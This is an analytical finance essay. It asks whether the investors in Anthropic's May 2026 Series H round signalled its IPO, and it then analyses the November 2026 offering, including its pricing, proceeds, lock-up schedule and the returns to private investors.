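All of this evidence comes from companies very different from Anthropic. The 202 companies with institutional investors were 15 years old on average and raised an average of $110 million in their IPOs. Anthropic was five years old and raised hundreds of times as much. The IPO sample also leaves out companies with more than one class of voting stock, so it would have excluded Anthropic.

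### The same investors in earlier rounds

If the mix of investors in May was a sign that an IPO was close, it should have differed from the mix in earlier rounds. The table lists the main investors in Anthropic's last three private rounds and in OpenAI's March 2026 round.

| Round | Mutual fund managers | Crossover and hedge funds | State investors | Suppliers | Time to IPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
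| Anthropic Series F, September 2025, $13 billion | Fidelity, T. Rowe Price, Baillie Gifford | Altimeter, Coatue, D1, XN | GIC, QIA | None named | 14 months |
| Anthropic Series G, February 2026, $30 billion | Fidelity, Baillie Gifford | Altimeter, Coatue, D1, Dragoneer, XN | GIC, MGX, QIA, Temasek | Microsoft, Nvidia | 9 months |
| OpenAI, March 2026, $122 billion | Fidelity, T. Rowe Price | Altimeter, Coatue, D1, Dragoneer | MGX, Temasek | Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia | Still private in December 2026 |
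| Anthropic Series H, May 2026, $65 billion | Capital Group, Fidelity, T. Rowe Price, Baillie Gifford | Altimeter, Coatue, D1, Dragoneer, XN | GIC, MGX, Temasek | Amazon, Micron, Samsung, SK hynix | 6 months |

Anthropic already had mutual fund managers, hedge funds and sovereign wealth funds as shareholders at the time of its Series F. Anthropic (2025) named 22 investors in that round, and 15 of them appeared again in May. Someone who took the Series F list as a sign of an IPO within a year would have been too early by more than two months.

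When Series G is included, the May list has only five firms that Anthropic had not named in either earlier round: Capital Group, Brookfield, DST Global, NTTVC and Situational Awareness. The others had already bought when an IPO was further away, so their buying again is weak evidence that it had come closer. GIC (2026) called its Series G investment an example of its "lifecycle investment approach", in which it supports a company through several stages. An investor that works this way would probably join each round whether or not an IPO came next.

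OpenAI's investor list is an even better comparison. OpenAI (2026) named 24 investment firms besides the Japanese technology investor SoftBank. Half of them invested in Anthropic's Series H, including three of the round's four lead investors (Altimeter, Dragoneer and Sequoia). Another four had invested in Anthropic's Series G.

At the time, people expected OpenAI to list soon too. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Turns to Wachtell for Latest Fundraising Round* (2026) described OpenAI's round as coming before a potential IPO later that year. In September, chief executive Sam Altman said the company would not rush to go public (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). By 1 December, OpenAI had moved the expected date to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

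Investors in OpenAI may therefore have expected an IPO in 2026, as investors in Anthropic did. An investor list can show at most what the investors expect, and a company can still change its plans.

The terms of a deal can reveal more than the investors' names. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI's round, but $35 billion of it depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). OpenAI thus had a direct financial reason to list, but it did not go public by the end of the year.

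### Companies that took the money and stayed private

OpenAI's delay may be short, but other companies have stayed private for years with the same kinds of investor. The software company Databricks raised $1 billion in February 2021 in a round led by the mutual fund manager Franklin Templeton. Fidelity, T. Rowe Price, BlackRock, Coatue, Amazon, Microsoft and an investment fund owned by Alphabet also took part. The mix was much like Anthropic's, and many people took it as preparation for an IPO, but Databricks was still private when MGX invested in 2026.

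Stripe raised more than $6.5 billion in March 2023 from investors including Baillie Gifford, General Catalyst, GIC and Temasek, all of which later invested in Anthropic. Stripe was still private at the end of 2025. Fidelity owned SpaceX shares for about 11 years before the company listed.

These examples show that such investors regularly join large rounds several years before any IPO, so the denominator of the ratio in Bayes' rule is far from zero. They don't establish how often large private companies delay going public, because the companies in them are well known partly for having stayed private so long.

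Companies like these also come to resemble listed companies before they list. The finance scholar Michelle Lowry writes that as private companies grow and more investors own them, they need governance closer to that of public companies. She adds that private capital has become easier to obtain, which helps companies grow by buying others before their IPOs. An investor list that resembles a listed company's may therefore indicate how large the company is more than how soon it will go public.

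### Whether the size of the round explains the list

Anthropic raised between $44.5 billion and $50 billion in Series H from investors other than the cloud companies. If the 28 investment firms had split that equally, each would have invested about $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion. Few venture funds can put that much into one company. Anthropic might have turned to mutual fund managers, large hedge funds and state investors simply because they had enough money.

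This explanation is partly right. The number of state investors on Anthropic's lists rose from two in Series F to four in Series G, as the rounds grew from $13 billion to $30 billion. But stock-market investors such as Fidelity, D1 and Jane Street had already joined Series E in March 2025, when Anthropic was raising far less than $50 billion. Size therefore explains the length of the list and the presence of the largest funds better than it explains why stock-market investors took part.

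A company can raise money from other sources, as OpenAI did. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes record $122 billion round at $852 billion valuation* (2026) reports that Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied $110 billion of the round and the broader group of investors only $12 billion. OpenAI also raised more than $3 billion from individuals through banks. Anthropic raised roughly four times that $12 billion from investors outside the cloud companies. A company that wants tens of billions of dollars without relying mainly on a few technology companies has to approach most of the firms on the May list, whether or not it plans an IPO.

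The size of the round may also have been evidence of an IPO, because a company that keeps needing such sums could eventually exhaust the private investors willing to provide them. OpenAI seems to have come close to that limit. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but cut this to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion after demand fell short, EconoTimes reported. It had raised about $11 billion by early December, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026).

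OpenAI's difficulties also reflect its finances, since Radar Digital put the company's operating losses at nearly 24 times Anthropic's. Nobody could have used this evidence in May, when Anthropic had more offers than it could accept. The size of the round was then ambiguous evidence about an IPO, because it showed that Anthropic needed far more money than most private companies but also gave it enough to wait before going public.

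### What outsiders already knew

The investor list was informative only if it added to what the public already knew about an IPO. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Anthropic had hired the law firm Wilson Sonsini to prepare for an IPO that could come in 2026. Anthropic replied that it had not decided when or whether to go public. By the day of the Series H announcement, press coverage such as Roytburg's article described an IPO as months away.

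Someone who had read these reports might have put the chance of an IPO within a year at 75%. If the investor list was 1.5 times as likely with an IPO coming as without one, seeing it would have raised that estimate to 82%. Even that increase is too large, because the investors had read the same reports. If the prospect of an IPO had attracted some of them, their presence partly reflected news already included in the 75%.

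The investors probably also knew things the public did not. Lawyers and auditors usually need months to prepare a draft S-1, and Anthropic submitted one four days after announcing the round. It must have been well into the work while negotiating with the lead investors, who could reasonably have asked about it. But most of the firms had also invested in earlier rounds, when a filing was further off, so an outsider could not tell from their names whether they had learned anything new.

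Capital Group is the main exception, because it was a large new investor that mostly buys listed shares. If its arrival was three times as likely with an IPO coming within a year as without one, the outsider's estimate would have risen from 75% to 90%. The factor of three is generous, because Capital Group also owned shares in OpenAI.

An outsider who used the investor list to predict the IPO was at most four days ahead of Anthropic's announcement of its draft S-1 on 1 June. That announcement was much stronger evidence than the list, because a company has little reason to pay for a draft and make it public knowledge unless it is seriously considering an IPO.

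The list stayed useful for longer as a guide to price and demand. The public had no detailed accounts until October, so the $589.01 a share that well-informed investors paid was some of the best evidence of what Anthropic might be worth. Even after the S-1 appeared, the announcements of the private rounds were still one of the few public records of the smaller institutional shareholders, because a prospectus normally names only directors, executives and holders of at least 5%, and no hedge fund or venture firm owned that much.

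## What the investors did when Anthropic went public

In the first weeks after the IPO, the Series H investors could buy more Anthropic shares but almost certainly could not sell the ones they had. Some of them planned to spend billions more in the offering. Outsiders could also compare the price these investors had paid in May with a market price for the first time, although the shares moved so much that the result depended heavily on the day.

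### From the price range to the first weeks of trading

Anthropic began marketing the IPO on 10 November. It offered 825 million Class A shares at $70 to $78 each, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). Two days later, Dina cited a Bloomberg report that investors had ordered several times as many shares as Anthropic was selling. Such figures tend to overstate demand, because funds that expect to receive only part of their order often ask for more shares than they want.

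Anthropic then enlarged the offering to 980 million shares and priced them at $83 each, 6% above the top of the range. Selling 825 million shares at the $74 midpoint would have raised $61 billion. The final offering raised $81 billion, before any extra shares for the underwriters.

Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50 on 19 November. The price fell to about $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17, up 17% from the IPO price, on a day when the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). If Anthropic had sold all its new shares at the closing price, including those in the private placement, it would have raised about $20 billion more. That is roughly $1.50 per outstanding share, which is one estimate of what the low offer price cost existing holders such as the Series H investors.

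The estimate soon looked too high. *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (Almazora, 2026) reported that the shares fell 8.5% on 20 November in a wider selloff in AI stocks. Dina gave the close as $88.91 and MarketWatch as $88.30. Dina's figure is more likely to be right, because a close of $88.30 would have been a fall of 9.1%.

Four days later, the shares traded below $83 for the first time, according to Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026). One analyst quoted there called the drop "the real price discovery", while analysts at Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush remained positive. The shares reached a low of $73.85 that week, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). At that low, someone who had bought at the opening trade was down 34%.

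By then the underwriters had lost one reason to buy shares. Banks in an IPO commonly sell more shares than the company first supplies, with an option to buy the rest from the company at the offer price. Anthropic's banks sold 1.127 billion shares against a base of 980 million, and could cover the other 147 million by using the option or buying on the market. If the price had dropped below $83 early enough, buying on the market would have been cheaper and would have supported the price.

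After the first day, however, the shares were at $97.17, and buying them on the market would have cost the banks about $2.1 billion more than paying the offer price. The banks used the whole option, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Exercises Full IPO Greenshoe, Removing Potential Stock Support* (2026) pointed out that this removed a possible source of demand. The shares fell below $83 two trading days after the offering closed.

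The shares recovered just as fast, rising 15.9% on 30 November to close at $106.45. On 3 December they gained another 8.3% and closed at a record, according to *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026), a brief report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. The next morning they touched $124.17, then dropped to $114.44 by 9:47 in New York, according to the same newspaper's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). That was 5.45% below the previous close, which must therefore have been about $121. AI stocks in general fell sharply that day (Choe, 2026, *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks...*).

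### How much Anthropic raised

Press reports put the size of the offering at $81.3 billion, $93.5 billion or $119.5 billion. All three figures are correct but include different shares. The table uses the share counts in Anthropic's closing announcement.

| Part of the sale | Shares | Value at $83 | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base offering, sold by Anthropic | 956,351,354 | $79.4 billion | $79.4 billion |
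| Base offering, sold by existing holders | 23,648,646 | $2.0 billion | $81.3 billion |
| Underwriters' option | 147,000,000 | $12.2 billion | $93.5 billion |
| Private placement with suppliers | 313,253,007 | $26.0 billion | $119.5 billion |

Anthropic raised about $117.6 billion before fees, nearly twice the headline figure for Series H. The other $2.0 billion of the proceeds went to existing holders.

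The $93.5 billion is the best measure of public demand, because the suppliers in the private placement had agreed to invest fixed sums whatever the price. But the 1.127 billion shares in the public offering were only about 8.4% of all shares outstanding, so demand for a small part of Anthropic set the price for the rest.

### The gain on a Series H share

Adjusted for the ten-for-one stock split, a Series H share cost $58.90. The next table compares that cost with the share prices in November and December. It also shows the return for someone who bought at the IPO price.

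| Price | Per share | Gain per Series H share | Series H return | Return from $83 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottom of the range | $70.00 | $11.10 | 19% | |
| Midpoint of the range | $74.00 | $15.10 | 26% | |
| IPO price, 18 November | $83.00 | $24.10 | 41% | |
| Opening trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $52.60 | 89% | 34% |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | $38.27 | 65% | 17% |
| Close, 20 November | $88.91 | $30.01 | 51% | 7% |
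| Low in the week of 23 November | $73.85 | $14.95 | 25% | −11% |
| Close, 30 November | $106.45 | $47.55 | 81% | 28% |
| Close, 3 December | About $121 | About $62 | About 105% | About 46% |
| 9:47 a.m., 4 December | $114.44 | $55.54 | 94% | 38% |

Series H investors would have gained 19% even at the bottom of Anthropic's first price range. They were still up about 25% when IPO buyers were losing money.

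The investors who paid full price in May spent a total of $59.5 billion on what became about 1.01 billion shares. Their paper gain was about $24 billion at the IPO price, $15 billion at the low and $63 billion at the close on 3 December. A fund that could not sell at $121 could only sell later, at whatever the price was then.

### Why the two valuations exaggerate the gain

Reports of the IPO valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, 55% more than the $965 billion valuation in May. A Series H investor had gained only 41%, because part of the increase came from a larger number of shares:

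*growth in valuation = growth in share price × growth in the number of shares counted*

At $83 a share, a $1.5 trillion valuation implies about 18.1 billion shares. The May valuation implies about 16.4 billion, adjusted for the split. The share price had risen about 41% and the share count about 10%, which together made the valuation about 55% higher.

Most of the extra 1.7 billion shares were probably the ones Anthropic sold in November, about 1.4 billion including the private placement. The rest could include new awards to employees or shares for the Public Benefit Fund. Buyers paid $117.6 billion for the November shares, which made the company more valuable but didn't make a share bought in May worth more than $83.

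A fund that invested $1 billion in Series H gained about $409 million at the IPO price, not the roughly $554 million that comparing the valuations suggests. Comparing valuations would also have overstated the gain two days later, when Dina reported a valuation of $1.6 trillion, including shares not yet issued. That was 66% above the May figure, while a Series H share had gained 51%.

Counting only outstanding shares at the IPO is the opposite mistake and gives an apparent gain of just 15%. Comparing split-adjusted share prices avoids both errors.

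### Existing investors who planned to buy more

钛媒体 reported on 18 November that Sequoia, ICONIQ, Lightspeed, Accel and Altimeter planned to buy billions of dollars of shares in the IPO. All except Accel were on the May list. Accel, a venture firm, had invested in Anthropic before, and a person familiar with its investments said it had put more money into Anthropic than into any other company. Altimeter's chief executive, Brad Gerstner, said his firm planned to invest $5 billion, the only figure given for an individual firm.

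At $83 a share, $5 billion would have bought about 60 million shares, or 5% of the public offering. The firm reportedly put more than $2 billion into Series H at $58.90 a share, so this would have been a large new investment at a price 41% higher.

Investors who already own shares in a company have a reason to say publicly that they want more. Lightspeed's $25 billion stake amounted to about 300 million shares, so each $1 rise in the share price added about $300 million to its value. News of the firm's plans could have encouraged other investors to order shares or accept a higher price. Altimeter's plan is harder to dismiss as promotion. A $2 billion Series H investment was worth about $2.8 billion at the IPO price, and the firm planned to invest much more new money than that. But it also owned shares from earlier rounds and did not have to spend the full amount it had announced.

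By early December, none of the five firms had published how many shares it received. The banks may have cut the firms' orders, since investors wanted several times the shares available. Gerstner's $5 billion therefore cannot be counted as money invested.

The next public evidence should come from quarterly filings. US investment managers with more than $100 million of listed US shares must normally report them to the SEC within 45 days of the end of each quarter, so the first reports that include Anthropic are due in mid-February 2027. They will show how many shares each manager held on 31 December, but not which of those were bought in the IPO and which began as preferred stock. An outsider would need to know a manager's earlier stake to work out what it had bought.

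### Who sold in the offering

According to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*, Anthropic was considering in August a plan to let existing shareholders sell in its IPO, whereas existing holders of SpaceX and the chip company Cerebras did not sell in those companies' 2026 IPOs. A large sale by the Series H investors would have been a bad sign for new buyers, because it would have meant that some of the best-informed holders wanted to exit their investment after six months.

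Existing holders sold only 23,648,646 shares, about 2% of the public offering. Anthropic did not name them in its closing announcement, but judging by the number of shares, they appear to have been the seven co-founders.

Dina reported that the seven founders planned to sell $1.75 billion of stock, or $250 million each if they divided it equally. At the $74 midpoint of the price range, that is 3,378,378 shares each, rounded down, or 23,648,646 in total.

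The match is too precise to be a coincidence, and it rules out another seller. The founders evidently fixed the number of shares before Anthropic set the final price. At $83 a share, they received about $280 million each, or $1.96 billion in total. Each founder owned about 240 million Class A shares, so each sold between 1% and 2% of that stake.

No outside fund therefore appears to have sold in the IPO. This is weaker evidence of confidence than it seems, because a fund that wanted to sell in November might have had no permitted way to do it. Forge notes that Anthropic, while private, treated any share transfer without its approval as void. Anthropic could also decide whose shares to include in the offering.

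Dina also reported that early employees sold $25 billion of stock in the first days of trading, but that is probably the value of the shares they were allowed to sell. Up to 315 million shares held by employees and other insiders, worth $26 billion at the IPO price, became eligible for sale on the first day. MarketWatch noted that nobody could yet know how many had been sold. That day's trading volume of 857 million shares doesn't show how many insiders sold, because the same share can be traded several times.

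### The staged lock-up

Anthropic chose to release existing shares for sale in stages, some much earlier and some later than under a standard lock-up, which would have released them all at once on 17 May 2027, 180 days after the date of the prospectus. The dates and maximum numbers below are from MarketWatch's summary of the prospectus.

| Date | Maximum newly eligible | Shares covered | Running total |
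| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million | Class A shares of employees, consultants, officers and directors other than the founders | 315 million |
| 15 December | 303 million | Class A and Class N | 618 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | Class A and Class N | 921 million |
| 19 January | 353 million | Class A and Class N | 1.27 billion |
| 2 February | 353 million | Class A and Class N | 1.63 billion |
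| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion | Further locked-up shares | About 3.3 billion |
| Later in 2027 | The rest | Further releases after each set of quarterly results | Up to about 15.5 billion |

By 2 February, the number of shares free to trade could rise from the 1.127 billion in the offering to about 2.75 billion. But the 1.63 billion released by then would be about a tenth of the shares under lock-up.

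The first release was for current and former Anthropic employees and board members, so it did not free the Series H funds' shares. The 15 December release is the earliest that might include them. It covers both Class A, the funds' usual class, and Class N. MarketWatch did not break these releases down by type of holder, so they may differ for crossover funds, cloud companies and founders.

A fund that invested $1 billion in Series H owns about 17 million shares. If each release is spread evenly over all 15.5 billion locked-up shares, the fund could sell about 2% of its stake on 15 December, or 330,000 shares, worth roughly $40 million at $121 each. By 2 February it could have sold between 8% and 9%. These percentages would be somewhat higher if the schedule excludes shares that Anthropic has not yet issued, but most of the fund's stake would still be locked up.

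This delay would affect a crossover fund with frequent withdrawals more than it would the other investors. The fund must report both rises and falls in the market price of its Anthropic shares, but it cannot yet sell most of them to pay departing clients. If the staged schedule covers the fund, it can start raising cash earlier than it might have under a single release in May.

### Whether the released shares will weigh on the price

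Michael Kramer, the founder of Mott Capital Management, argued in MarketWatch that Anthropic's shares faced an oversupply. The 303 million shares due to become available for sale on 15 December equal 27% of the public offering, and would be worth about $37 billion at $121 a share. Another 1.7 billion would follow soon after the annual results. Kramer thought the price might keep drifting lower if holders sold.

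Research gives the argument some support. *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (2001), by Laura Field and Gordon Hanka, examined 1,948 lock-ups at US companies. When the lock-ups ended, trading volume rose permanently by about 40% and the shares fell about 1.5% more than expected over three days. The effects were larger at companies with venture capital investors, who sold more aggressively than executives and other holders.

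However, a 1.5% fall is small compared with the share price's 15.9% rise in one day. Most of the lock-ups in the study also ended on a single date, whereas Anthropic's releases are spread over about a year. Spreading them out reduces the risk of many shares reaching the market at once, but buyers could worry about the next release for longer.

The main reply to the oversupply argument is that holders need not sell their eligible shares, as Kramer acknowledged. GIC wrote that it would stay invested beyond the IPO, and the plans of Sequoia, ICONIQ, Lightspeed and Altimeter suggest that they wanted larger stakes at $83. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go* described a similar reluctance to sell, even though at least four venture firms stood to make ten times their money.

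Those intentions are more believable at $83 than at $121. An investor who thought the shares were cheap at the IPO price may not think so after a rise of nearly half. A very large gain can also force a manager to sell, whatever Anthropic's prospects, because the holding has become too big a part of the fund. Venture firms may hand shares to the universities and foundations that back them, which will decide for themselves whether to sell.

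Demand may also grow because Anthropic was due to join the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on the exchange. Funds that track an index have to buy its members whatever the price, and *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), a German report on the site FinanzNachrichten.de, suggested that joining could lift Anthropic's share price further. But traders often buy before these funds do, so the December price may already have included some of the effect.

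Buyers could also have allowed for the lock-up when deciding what to pay, because its dates were in the prospectus. But they could not know how many holders would sell. A price fall around 15 December would therefore be better evidence of unexpectedly heavy selling than of an effect of the lock-up itself.

The share price rose from $88.91 to about $121 in the two weeks after Kramer's article, so demand was strong enough to absorb whatever employees sold. This does not refute the argument, because no shares from the later releases had yet reached the market.

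### Which readings of the May round held up

Anyone who took the May investor list as a sign of an IPO within a year was right, but an IPO already seemed likely without the list, so the outcome is weak evidence that the list was a reliable sign. The exact timing was uncertain even for people close to the process. The Standard reported in August that Anthropic was planning to list in late September or early October. The company listed about seven weeks later than that.

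The events better support the view that $965 billion was not an inflated price. The lowest price in the first weeks of trading was still 25% above what the Series H investors had paid, despite a severe fall in technology stocks. Dina reported that the Nasdaq lost 10% in the week of the IPO, its worst week since early 2020. If the syndicate had badly overpaid in May, that would have been a likely time for it to show.

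But Anthropic was a larger business by November. Its annual pace of sales had risen 43%, from $47 billion in May to about $67 billion in the third quarter, while the IPO price was 41% above the Series H price. On this rough comparison, public buyers paid about as much for each dollar of annual sales as the private investors had. The third-quarter figure is a three-month average, though, and sales were probably running faster by the time of the IPO.

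On that evidence, the Series H investors did not get a large discount in May. They gained mainly because the company grew as quickly as they had hoped, and they would have borne the loss if it had not. Profitability also improved. According to Dina, Anthropic earned $1.72 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter, up from 68 cents a year earlier.

The December price is less useful for judging the May investment. AiSeek, citing the New York Post, linked the rebound to speculation that Anthropic was about to announce a way to break a powerful form of encryption. Investors in May could not have included that in their estimates, so it was partly luck that their money had doubled by 3 December.

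A third possible reading was that the list pointed to strong demand at the IPO. Institutional demand was strong enough for Anthropic to sell 19% more shares than it first proposed, at a price above its range. Some of that demand came from investors who had bought in May, as one would expect if the list indicated future buyers. Interest from the public was more mixed. Almazora reported that individual investors rushed to buy the shares on the first day, but that most clients of the fund company Vanguard who manage their own accounts stayed out. Vanguard is best known for index funds, so its clients may be less inclined than most investors to buy a newly listed stock.

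It is too early to tell whether the May investors will be long-term shareholders. Until 15 December, outsiders cannot distinguish the funds that want to sell from those that want to hold. The filings due in February will cover holdings only up to 31 December, after one release of at most 303 million shares, so outsiders will learn little from them about what the funds do once they can sell most of their stock.
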